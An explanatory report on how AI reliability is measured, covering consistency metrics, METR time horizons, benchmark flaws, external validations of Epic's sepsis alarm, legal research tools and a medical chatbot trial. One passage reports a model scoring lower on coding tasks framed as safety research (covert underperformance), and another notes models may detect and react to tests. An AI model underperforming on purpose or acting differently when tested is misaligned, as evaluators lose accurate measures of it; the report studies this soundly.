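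They also showed why testing one answer per question isn't enough. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely reply to each. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply. The method requires control of the model's internals, so an evaluator who can only send questions to a commercial model can't use it.

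For still rarer failures, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks the probability into a product of larger ones. If 1 input in 100 brings the model to a warning level, and 1 in 100 of those causes a failure, the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester can estimate each of the larger probabilities from a few thousand samples.

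Testers can also extrapolate from near misses. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined a method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025. The tester scores how close the model comes to failure on each test input, fits a straight line to the highest scores on a suitable scale, and extends the line to the much larger number of inputs in real use. On user messages marked as toxic, with the chance of an offensive opening word as the score, the method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested. They give one general reason this can happen. If one message in a hundred million causes a failure, a test with a million messages will probably contain none of them, while a deployment with ten billion will contain about a hundred, and scores on ordinary messages may not reveal the risk. They propose training models so that their rare failures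 follow the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60.

All of these estimates hold only for the inputs used to produce them. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often twelve models consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and the results varied substantially with the choice of prompts as well as with the model. A triage tester who has one recording of a caller saying "my chest feels tight" therefore has little evidence about how the system will handle a caller who says "it's like someone is sitting on me".

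## Laboratory tests of how consistently AI systems perform

The triage calculation used each recorded emergency once. But a system built on a language model can handle the same call correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, so a test with one run per call can't show whether a failure was due to a hard call or to chance. Researchers therefore repeat tasks in the laboratory, where they can also reword the instructions or deliberately break a tool the system uses to see what changes.

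### Several attempts at the same task

Suppose three agents each process the same 100 insurance claims many times, and all three average 80% correct. Agent A gets the same 80 claims right every time and the same 20 wrong. Agent B has an 80% chance of getting each claim right. Agent C always gets the same 50 claims right and has a 60% chance of getting each of the others right.

Two measures tell them apart. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

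pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^*k* = *p*^*k*.

With five attempts, agent B scores 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97%, on pass@5 and 0.8^5, or 33%, on pass^5.

| Agent | Average success | Pass@5 | Pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| B | 80% | 99.97% | 33% | 0.36 |
| C | 80% | 99.5% | 54% | 0.52 |

The last column is a measure that Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University use in their study of agents. If a share *p* of the runs on a task succeed, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails every run therefore scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate. The measure also requires many runs per task. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0 in the long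 run, but with only five runs per task it would average 0.2, because some tasks would look consistent by chance.

An insurer that has to treat similar claims the same way needs an agent with a high pass^*k*. If every claim is different and arrives once, agents A and B make the same number of mistakes, but the insurer can reduce them in different ways. As in the pharmacy, a person can take over the kinds of claim that agent A gets wrong. With agent B, the insurer can run each claim five times and take the majority decision, which would be right 94% of the time. Voting doesn't help with agent A, or with actions that take effect immediately, such as paying a refund.

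### Twelve measures of reliability

The Princeton researchers compared how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other industries judge reliability, and identified four dimensions from this comparison: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They divided these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

Consistency covers an agent's actions and its use of time and money, as well as the outcome. Two measures compare the agent's actions across runs, one by the mix of action types and the other by their order. An agent that reaches the right answer in a different way each time is harder to audit. Another measure tracks how much the time and money spent vary between runs.

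The researchers measure robustness by dividing accuracy under altered conditions by normal accuracy and capping the result at 1. The altered conditions are failing tools, data in a new format and reworded instructions. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% when users reword their instructions scores 0.75.

Predictability depends on whether a user can tell from the agent's stated confidence which results to check. To measure calibration, the researchers group tasks by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share the agent got right. They average the gaps, weighted by group size, and subtract the result from 1. Suppose an agent states 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70% right. Its calibration is perfect, but a user can't tell from its confidence which answers are wrong. A second agent, also right 70% of the time, states 95% confidence for its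 right answers and 30% for its wrong ones. The gaps are 5 and 30 points, with a weighted average of 12.5, so its calibration is only 0.875. The second agent is still far more useful, because a user can catch every error by checking the answers with stated confidence below 50%.

The study therefore also measures discrimination, which is how often a success has higher confidence than a failure when one of each is compared. It also uses the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. The first agent has a Brier score of 0.79 and the second 0.97.

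Safety here has a narrow meaning: how often an agent breaks rules such as checking a caller's identity, and how bad the breaches are. Compliance is the share of tasks without a breach. For severity, a minor breach counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a breach) × (average severity of those breaches).

The researchers leave the safety score out of their overall average because averaging could hide a rare catastrophe. The safety score can also hide a serious breach. Three minor breaches and one serious one in 100 tasks give a score of 0.9825, and so do seven minor ones. A buyer with a separate limit for serious failures, like the triage authority, therefore needs the number of breaches at each level of severity.

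### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which later models have surpassed. The study used two established benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It took 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work such as finding information on the web and working through files. It also used 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds.

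Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also used another model to reword each instruction in five ways, introduced tool faults with 20% probability, and changed the format of data and tools. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, so most of the remaining variation came from the computing hardware and how busy it was.

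Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and close to nothing on GAIA, perhaps because open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways. The separate measures moved very unevenly:

- Outcome consistency stayed low for all models. Agents tended to choose similar types of action each time but in a different order, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.
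- Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats, yet many still stumbled when the same request came in different words.
- Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.
- Recent models broke far fewer rules, and serious breaches were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach.

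The third finding matters most when staff are expected to catch an agent's errors. A newer agent's confidence may be about right on average but still give staff little help in choosing which answers to check.

The study has several limits, most of which the researchers state themselves. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and other measures were possible. The language model that judged breaches can make mistakes. Turning off randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in settings chosen for accuracy. OpenAI and Google provided computing credits for the experiments, although their models did no better than Anthropic's. Readers of an early version found a mistake in the outcome consistency calculation, which the researchers corrected. Readers could find the mistake because the method was public, whereas outsiders can seldom check a vendor's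 own figures this way.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how hard a task can be before an agent starts to fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, with success falling as the human time rises. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those success rates. The agent itself usually works for several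 times less than that.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), citing METR's report, gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% therefore meant choosing tasks less than a fifth as long. METR also looked at GPT-5's repeated runs on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

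The horizons have grown quickly. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at a 50% success rate and about an hour at 80%. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is presumably for a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon is still between a fifth and a fourteenth of the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, it is now about three to eight hours.

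High-stakes uses need far more than 80% reliability, but METR does not report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Under the zero-failure rule, a claim of 99% reliability takes about 300 trials of the relevant length without a failure, while METR's whole suite has 228 tasks of all lengths. Extending GPT-5's fitted curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 30 seconds. The true horizon may be even shorter. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results and found that 2-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks, so shortening a task within that range would improve reliability little.

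METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite had too few long tasks, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* shows. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the rest. The best models were solving most of the tasks, which left few failures for estimating the task length at which their success rate falls to 50%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added much longer tasks.

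The figures for how long tasks take people are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these figures as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's chart is therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how long a task a particular model can complete.

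### Tests against a professional standard

A program can score most of METR's tasks automatically, but for much professional work, a person has to decide whether the result is good enough. The November update included some work of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

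The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often an AI agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as that of the professional whom the client paid. The best agent at launch scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

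Two equally good freelancers doing the same projects would each match or beat the other on at least half of them, but not on all, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean a failure rate of 58.7%. By this measure, the best agent is getting close to an ordinary professional. The index doesn't establish whether the agent is reliable, because it doesn't measure how bad the weaker work was. A dull logo and a building plan with a missing staircase would both count as one project lost.

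In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026), the research institute Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard the institute sets for its employees.

### Whether reliability follows capability

If models become more reliable as they become more capable, a buyer can wait for the next one. Otherwise, developers have to work on reliability separately from capability, and evaluators have to measure the two separately.

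METR has the best evidence that reliability follows capability. Its 50% and 80% horizons, the lengths of task that models complete 50% and 80% of the time, have grown at similar rates, and it expects a similar trend at higher success rates. If so, later models will succeed 80% of the time on tasks that today's models complete half the time. For GPT-5, the two horizons were about two and a half doublings apart, or nine months at the current pace. On the same curve, going from 90% to 99% takes a little over four doublings, or about 15 months, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as long again. This agrees with the Princeton researchers' view that the two steps are about equally hard, but it implies that systems will reach high reliability eventually. At that pace, a system that now handles 90% of some kind of call would, in about three years, make only 4 errors in 10,000 calls.

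The arithmetic depends on a trend and a curve that nobody has tested at such high success rates. Still, other evidence suggests a similar conclusion. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's own researchers give agents increasingly complex tasks and that the agents succeed more often. Larger models in the Princeton study also generally had better calibration, robustness and safety.

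Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly reliable, but reply that no current model is close to perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. In their own results, accuracy improved greatly while consistency improved only slightly.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with records of how OpenAI's and Google's staff use agents. Naam estimates from benchmark scores that the best model on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's internal data, implying an internal figure of about 12 minutes. The ratio is probably too high, since the 80% horizon of three to eight hours estimated above would be 15 to 40 times the internal figure. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks staff hand over may be impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they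 are. Even so, the gap is too large to ignore, and OpenAI's results for different kinds of work suggest part of the reason. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models.

METR and the Princeton team are partly measuring different things. METR counts how often agents succeed, while the Princeton team designed its measures to exclude the success rate as far as possible and to show whether the remaining failures are repeatable and whether the agent gives warning of them. Both can be right, since failures are becoming rarer but the ones that remain are not much easier to foresee. For unattended use, the falling failure rate matters most, so waiting for a better model may work. Where staff check the output, the benefit of a better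 model is less clear, because they may find rarer errors without warning signs harder to catch.

### Where laboratory scores mislead

Errors in a test can make an AI agent look less reliable than it is. Cuadron and colleagues reported in 2025 that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench had errors, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 in the Princeton study. When they compared the original and corrected sets, accuracy was much higher on the corrected one. Calibration also improved, since an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. METR found problems in its own task suite too, and for version 1.1 it removed 15 tasks and changed 53, in many cases because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily get the points without doing the work.

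Errors in the answer key matter more as systems get better. If 1% of the key's answers are wrong, a perfect system scores 99%, and nobody can use the test to show that a system fails less than once in 100 cases. Testing the triage system against its limit of 4 in 10,000 would require a key with almost no errors in 7,500 emergencies. Such a key would be hard to produce because doctors disagree about what counts as an emergency.

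The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR moved to version 1.1, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, mostly because the tasks had changed. METR describes its tasks as cleaner than real work, because the instructions include everything the agent needs and success is clearly defined. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Hospital tasks are messier still, since referral letters may contradict each other and the person who can explain why may be unavailable.

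Laboratories also tend to test a model inside one software set-up, or scaffold, which gives it tools and manages its steps, so the score applies to that combination of model and scaffold. The Princeton study used one scaffold for each benchmark. METR ran five models in both its old and new scaffolds and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old one. The differences were fairly small, but a buyer's scaffold, with its own tools, instructions and records, may differ from the laboratory's much more than METR's two differed from each other.

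Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested. Benchmark tasks are often public, so a model may have been trained on them, and an agent with web access can look up the answers. Tasks can also look like tests because they are tidy and complete, and the people in them have no history with the organisation. If these signs make a model more or less careful, repeating the test would not reveal the change, because the signs would be the same every time and the model's behaviour could be perfectly consistent.

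The way a task is described may affect an AI system's score. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when coding tasks were presented as safety research and about 16% when matched tasks were presented as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

Evaluators can make it harder for a system to recognize a test by writing new tasks each time and using real material, as Williams and colleagues did when they replayed ChatGPT conversations. They can also vary the framing, as OpenAI did, and treat any difference in the scores as part of the margin of error. A more direct check is to compare the laboratory score with the system's results on ordinary work that nothing marks as a test. For the triage service, the silent trial alongside the nurses would supply those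 results, using calls that look like any others.

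## Tests of finished products on real medical and legal work

The silent trial suggested for the triage service is an example of external validation, which means testing a finished product on cases from somewhere other than where its makers developed it. Several hospital systems have tested AI products this way. The hospitals tested the commercial versions on patients as they arrived, so the results don't depend on a laboratory's choice of tasks. Tests of legal products have been less realistic because the researchers wrote the questions themselves.

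### The steps of an external validation

The tester first locks the product's version and every setting that affects its output. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and left the model unchanged throughout the test period of nearly six months.

The cases should come from a site that gave the developer no data, and it is safest to include every patient who arrives in a set period. Dutta and colleagues used 198,494 visits to nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system. The visits were new, but the test was not fully external because the same hospitals had trained the vendor's design on their own earlier records.

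Someone then has to establish the right answer for each case without looking at the product's output. Doctors can do this by reading the records, but 198,494 were too many to read, so the researchers had a program apply written definitions of sepsis and checked its answers on 35 records. The last step is to compare the results with the vendor's figures, which is fair only if both use the same measure and the same definition of the illness.

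Dutta and colleagues stored the alarm's scores without showing them to staff. Staff who see an alarm may order blood cultures and antibiotics because of it. Researchers often use those orders to decide who had sepsis, so showing the alarm to staff can make it more likely to be counted as correct. But a silent test can't show what staff would have done with the alarms.

A small hospital may struggle to run such a test alone. It needs about 370 sepsis cases to measure, within five percentage points, the share that an alarm catches. If 3.3% of its patients develop sepsis, collecting that many cases takes more than 11,000 hospital stays.

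### Why the same product gives more false alarms elsewhere

Suppose a scan reader flags 90% of the patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). A specialist clinic where 20% of patients are ill uses it, and so does a screening programme where 1% are ill. For every 1,000 patients, the results are:

| | Clinic | Screening programme |
|---|---|---|
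| Ill patients flagged | 180 of 200 | 9 of 10 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 40 of 800 | about 50 of 990 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 82% | 15% |

In general, if *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the specificity and *π* the share of patients who are ill, the share of alarms that are right is

*sπ* / (*sπ* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *π*)).

A doctor who learned to trust the reader at the clinic would be wrong to trust it as much in screening. It would have to flag only 2 of the 990 healthy people, instead of 50, for 82% of its alarms to be right there too.

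*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested a sepsis alarm on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the stays. The alarm had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, and only 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the patients change, but often they don't. In the Boston test, 13.7% of alarms were right for patients over 69, compared with 22.9% for those under 34, even though sepsis was ten times as common in the older group. By the formula alone, the older group's alarms should have been right far more often. They were right less often because the alarm flagged about a third of the older patients without sepsis, but fewer than 1% of the younger ones. Old and very sick people have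 abnormal readings for many reasons. An earlier version of the same product also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### The first test of Epic's sepsis alarm

Both of these tests concerned a sepsis alarm made by Epic Systems. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use Epic's record-keeping software. Epic released the first version of the alarm in 2018. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the company built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The alarm scores each patient every 15 minutes, and hospitals choose the score that triggers an alert.

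In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis alarm, in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They applied the alarm to 38,455 past stays at the university's hospitals, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the alert level the hospitals had adopted, the alarm flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

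Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company also said the alarm would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

The complaint about the alert level is weak, because the level was within Epic's recommended range and the AUC doesn't depend on it. A higher level would have missed more than the 67% of cases missed at this one. The point about the 183 patients is better. They had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly, and the researchers cited them as a sign of how little the alarm added. Over the study's ten and a half months, staff would have had to examine about 22 flagged patients a day and would have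 found one of the 183 about every other day. A hospital with a dedicated team might accept that workload, but one that sends every alert to a busy ward nurse probably would not.

Most of the gap between the two AUC figures came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered its definition of little use to hospitals or patients. An alarm that went off as the doctor ordered antibiotics would count as a correct prediction, even though it gave the doctor no new information. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotics as an input. Dutta and colleagues cite a later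 study in which its AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment began.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that uses a different type of model and that hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had trained it locally. Andrew Wong also led the 2021 study. The old version kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

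| Test | Version | AUC | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 | 12%, catching 33% of cases |
| Wong and colleagues | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14%, catching 60% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2, locally trained | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26%, catching 60% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, locally trained | 0.89 | 20%, catching 60% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, not locally trained | 0.86 | 14.5%, catching 62% |

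This time the outside results agree with the vendor's. Epic had told Wong and colleagues that its own tests gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. The new version also depends much less on clinicians having already noticed sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop, to 0.75, when they stopped counting at the first order for a lactic acid test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

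Even so, a hospital can't assume that it will get the published figures. To catch 60% of cases, one of the four health systems had to set the alert level at 14 and another at 37. The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the alarm gives no reliable score that early without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of cases there.

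Results also depend on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues scored the same alarm on the same patients under three official definitions and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94, with the number of sepsis cases ranging from 2,366 to 5,832. The mix of patients mattered too. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and most of them were easy to tell apart from sepsis patients. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants help with its admitted patients.

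Many hospitals have not moved to the better version. In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Hospitals commonly install such alarms without testing them locally, so some may not know how well their version performs on their own patients.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

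All the figures in the table count each patient once, although the alarm produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues showed how much this matters. In their count by patient, they judged people with sepsis by their highest score in the eight hours before it began, and everyone else by their highest score during the whole stay. This makes the alarm look better because it ignores false alerts given to sepsis patients earlier in their stay, and because patients without sepsis tend to go home sooner, which leaves less time for a false alert.

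For each hour of every stay, the researchers then took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the share of alerts that were correct fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals mute an alarm for some hours after it goes off. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones.

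Wong and colleagues also counted by individual score and got higher AUCs, from 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. They used a different method and a locally trained model, so the results are not directly comparable. Which count a hospital should use depends on what it does with the alerts. If an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, counting by patient makes sense. If a nurse has to respond to every alert, counting by individual score is closer to what the nurse experiences.

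### Summaries of patient records

Software that writes patient summaries is harder to test than an alarm, which is right or wrong about each patient, because two good summaries of the same patient can differ. By May 2025, 374 of Epic's customers were using some form of its generative AI, according to slides published by the University of Texas System (2025).

In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues tested one of these products, Epic IP Insights, at the Mount Sinai health system in New York. They collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that they built an AI checker to split each summary into single factual statements and look for ones the system had made up (hallucinations). In 671 summaries, the checker flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements, or about seven per summary.

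This figure depends on the checker, which the researchers had validated against physicians on only five summaries. The checker and the physicians agreed on 97% of 295 statements. If the checker had wrongly flagged a correct statement in every disagreement, and the same pattern held for the other summaries, the true rate would be about 9%. If it had instead missed an error every time, the true rate would be about 15%. Five summaries are too few to rule out a larger mistake. When real errors are rare, most of a checker's flags can also be wrong, as happened in a pilot of another record tool. An automated judge flagged few errors, and when people rechecked a subset, they found that the patient's chart supported most of the claims it had flagged.

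Even an exact error rate would count a wrong date the same as an invented allergy, and it would not count omissions. On average, the product drew on 5.8% of a patient's available notes. Hospital notes repeat each other a great deal, so a small selection could contain everything important, but only a count of the important facts left out would show whether it did.

The researchers also had the product write 385 summaries a second time. Only 37.9% of the new summaries had the same meaning as the first version, though some of the differences may be harmless changes in what the summary includes.

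NYU Langone Health compared summaries drafted by a generative tool inside Epic's software with summaries written by physicians, using 100 admissions. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI's drafts than of physicians' drafts, but that senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI's. Stanford University (2026) reported more favourable results from a small pilot of a tool for writing discharge summaries. Errors were rare, and physicians reported much less burnout. Because Stanford's own medical school had developed the tool, other hospitals would need to repeat the test before relying on its results.

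### Legal research tools

Lawyers can buy AI research tools that search a database of cases and statutes and write an answer from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) was the first independent test of these products. The 2024 preprint quotes marketing in which Casetext wrote of "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters wrote of avoiding them, and LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations.

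The researchers wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered them before the test, so that they could not drop inconvenient ones afterwards. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary by the same team, reports that LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each gave false information in more than 17% of their answers. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, did so in about a third. GPT-4, a general-purpose model without the legal databases, did so in 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Searching a database therefore reduced false information but did not eliminate it, as the marketing had suggested it would.

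LexisNexis's guarantee covered only citations, though a lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" in an advertisement may not realize this. A tool can cite a real case, with a working link, and still misstate what the court decided. The company could therefore keep its promise while its product gave a wrong answer to one question in six.

Vendors have a fairer objection to the choice of questions, which the researchers designed to probe the tools rather than drawing them from a law firm's work. If the questions are harder than what lawyers usually ask, the error rate in practice is lower than 17%. It could also be higher in an obscure area of law that the questions barely covered. With about 200 questions, the 17% has a margin of error of about five points either way from chance alone, but nobody can calculate a margin for the choice of questions. The ranking of the products is more reliable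 than the rates because the products were tested on the same kinds of questions.

The results are also old. LLRX notes that the versions tested date from May 2024 and that newer generations of models have generally made fewer errors. Another article on the site, *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), advises caution because the products appear to be older versions. Epic's alarm improved a great deal between versions, and legal tools may have too, but a 2024 error rate can't show by how much. Repeating the original questions on the current products would give a direct comparison, although vendors have had two years to tune their products to those questions. A law firm could avoid that problem by using questions from its own closed cases that its lawyers have already answered.

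## Controlled experiments with people using or checking the system

The tests of sepsis alarms and legal research tools measured the products without their users. In practice, a nurse responds to the alarm and a lawyer reads the draft, and many organisations justify using an imperfect system on the grounds that this person will catch its errors. An experiment can show whether the person catches enough of them.

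### How to test a human check

In the simplest experiment, researchers randomly assign people to work on the same cases with or without the system, then compare the results. This shows whether the system helps people, but not whether they catch its mistakes, since a good system can raise average performance even if nobody questions it. To measure how well people catch mistakes, researchers give them a mix of correct and deliberately wrong outputs, without saying which is which, and count how often they reach the right answer when the output is wrong.

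People can also overrule the system when it is right. Suppose it makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share *e* of them wrong. If staff catch a share *c* of the wrong ones and overturn a share *o* of the right ones, the error rate of the pair is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*.

If a system errs in 10% of cases, and the staff checking it catch half of those errors but overturn 2% of its right answers, the error rate falls to 6.8%. If a new version errs in only 1% of cases and the staff work as before, the combined error rate is about 2.5%, which is worse than the system alone. Keeping the staff might still make sense if the errors they catch do far more harm than the ones they introduce.

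### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), most of them at the University of Oxford, tested language models as medical advisers. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. For each scenario, they agreed on the best of five courses of action, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of three models or to a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home.

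When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

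Information got lost in both directions between people and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, often because people had left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user began with incomplete information, and in only seven of those did the user add to it later. People then failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions in people's final answers. The advice was also sometimes inconsistent. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

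Tests without human participants did not predict these results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions, while people using it scored below 20%. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

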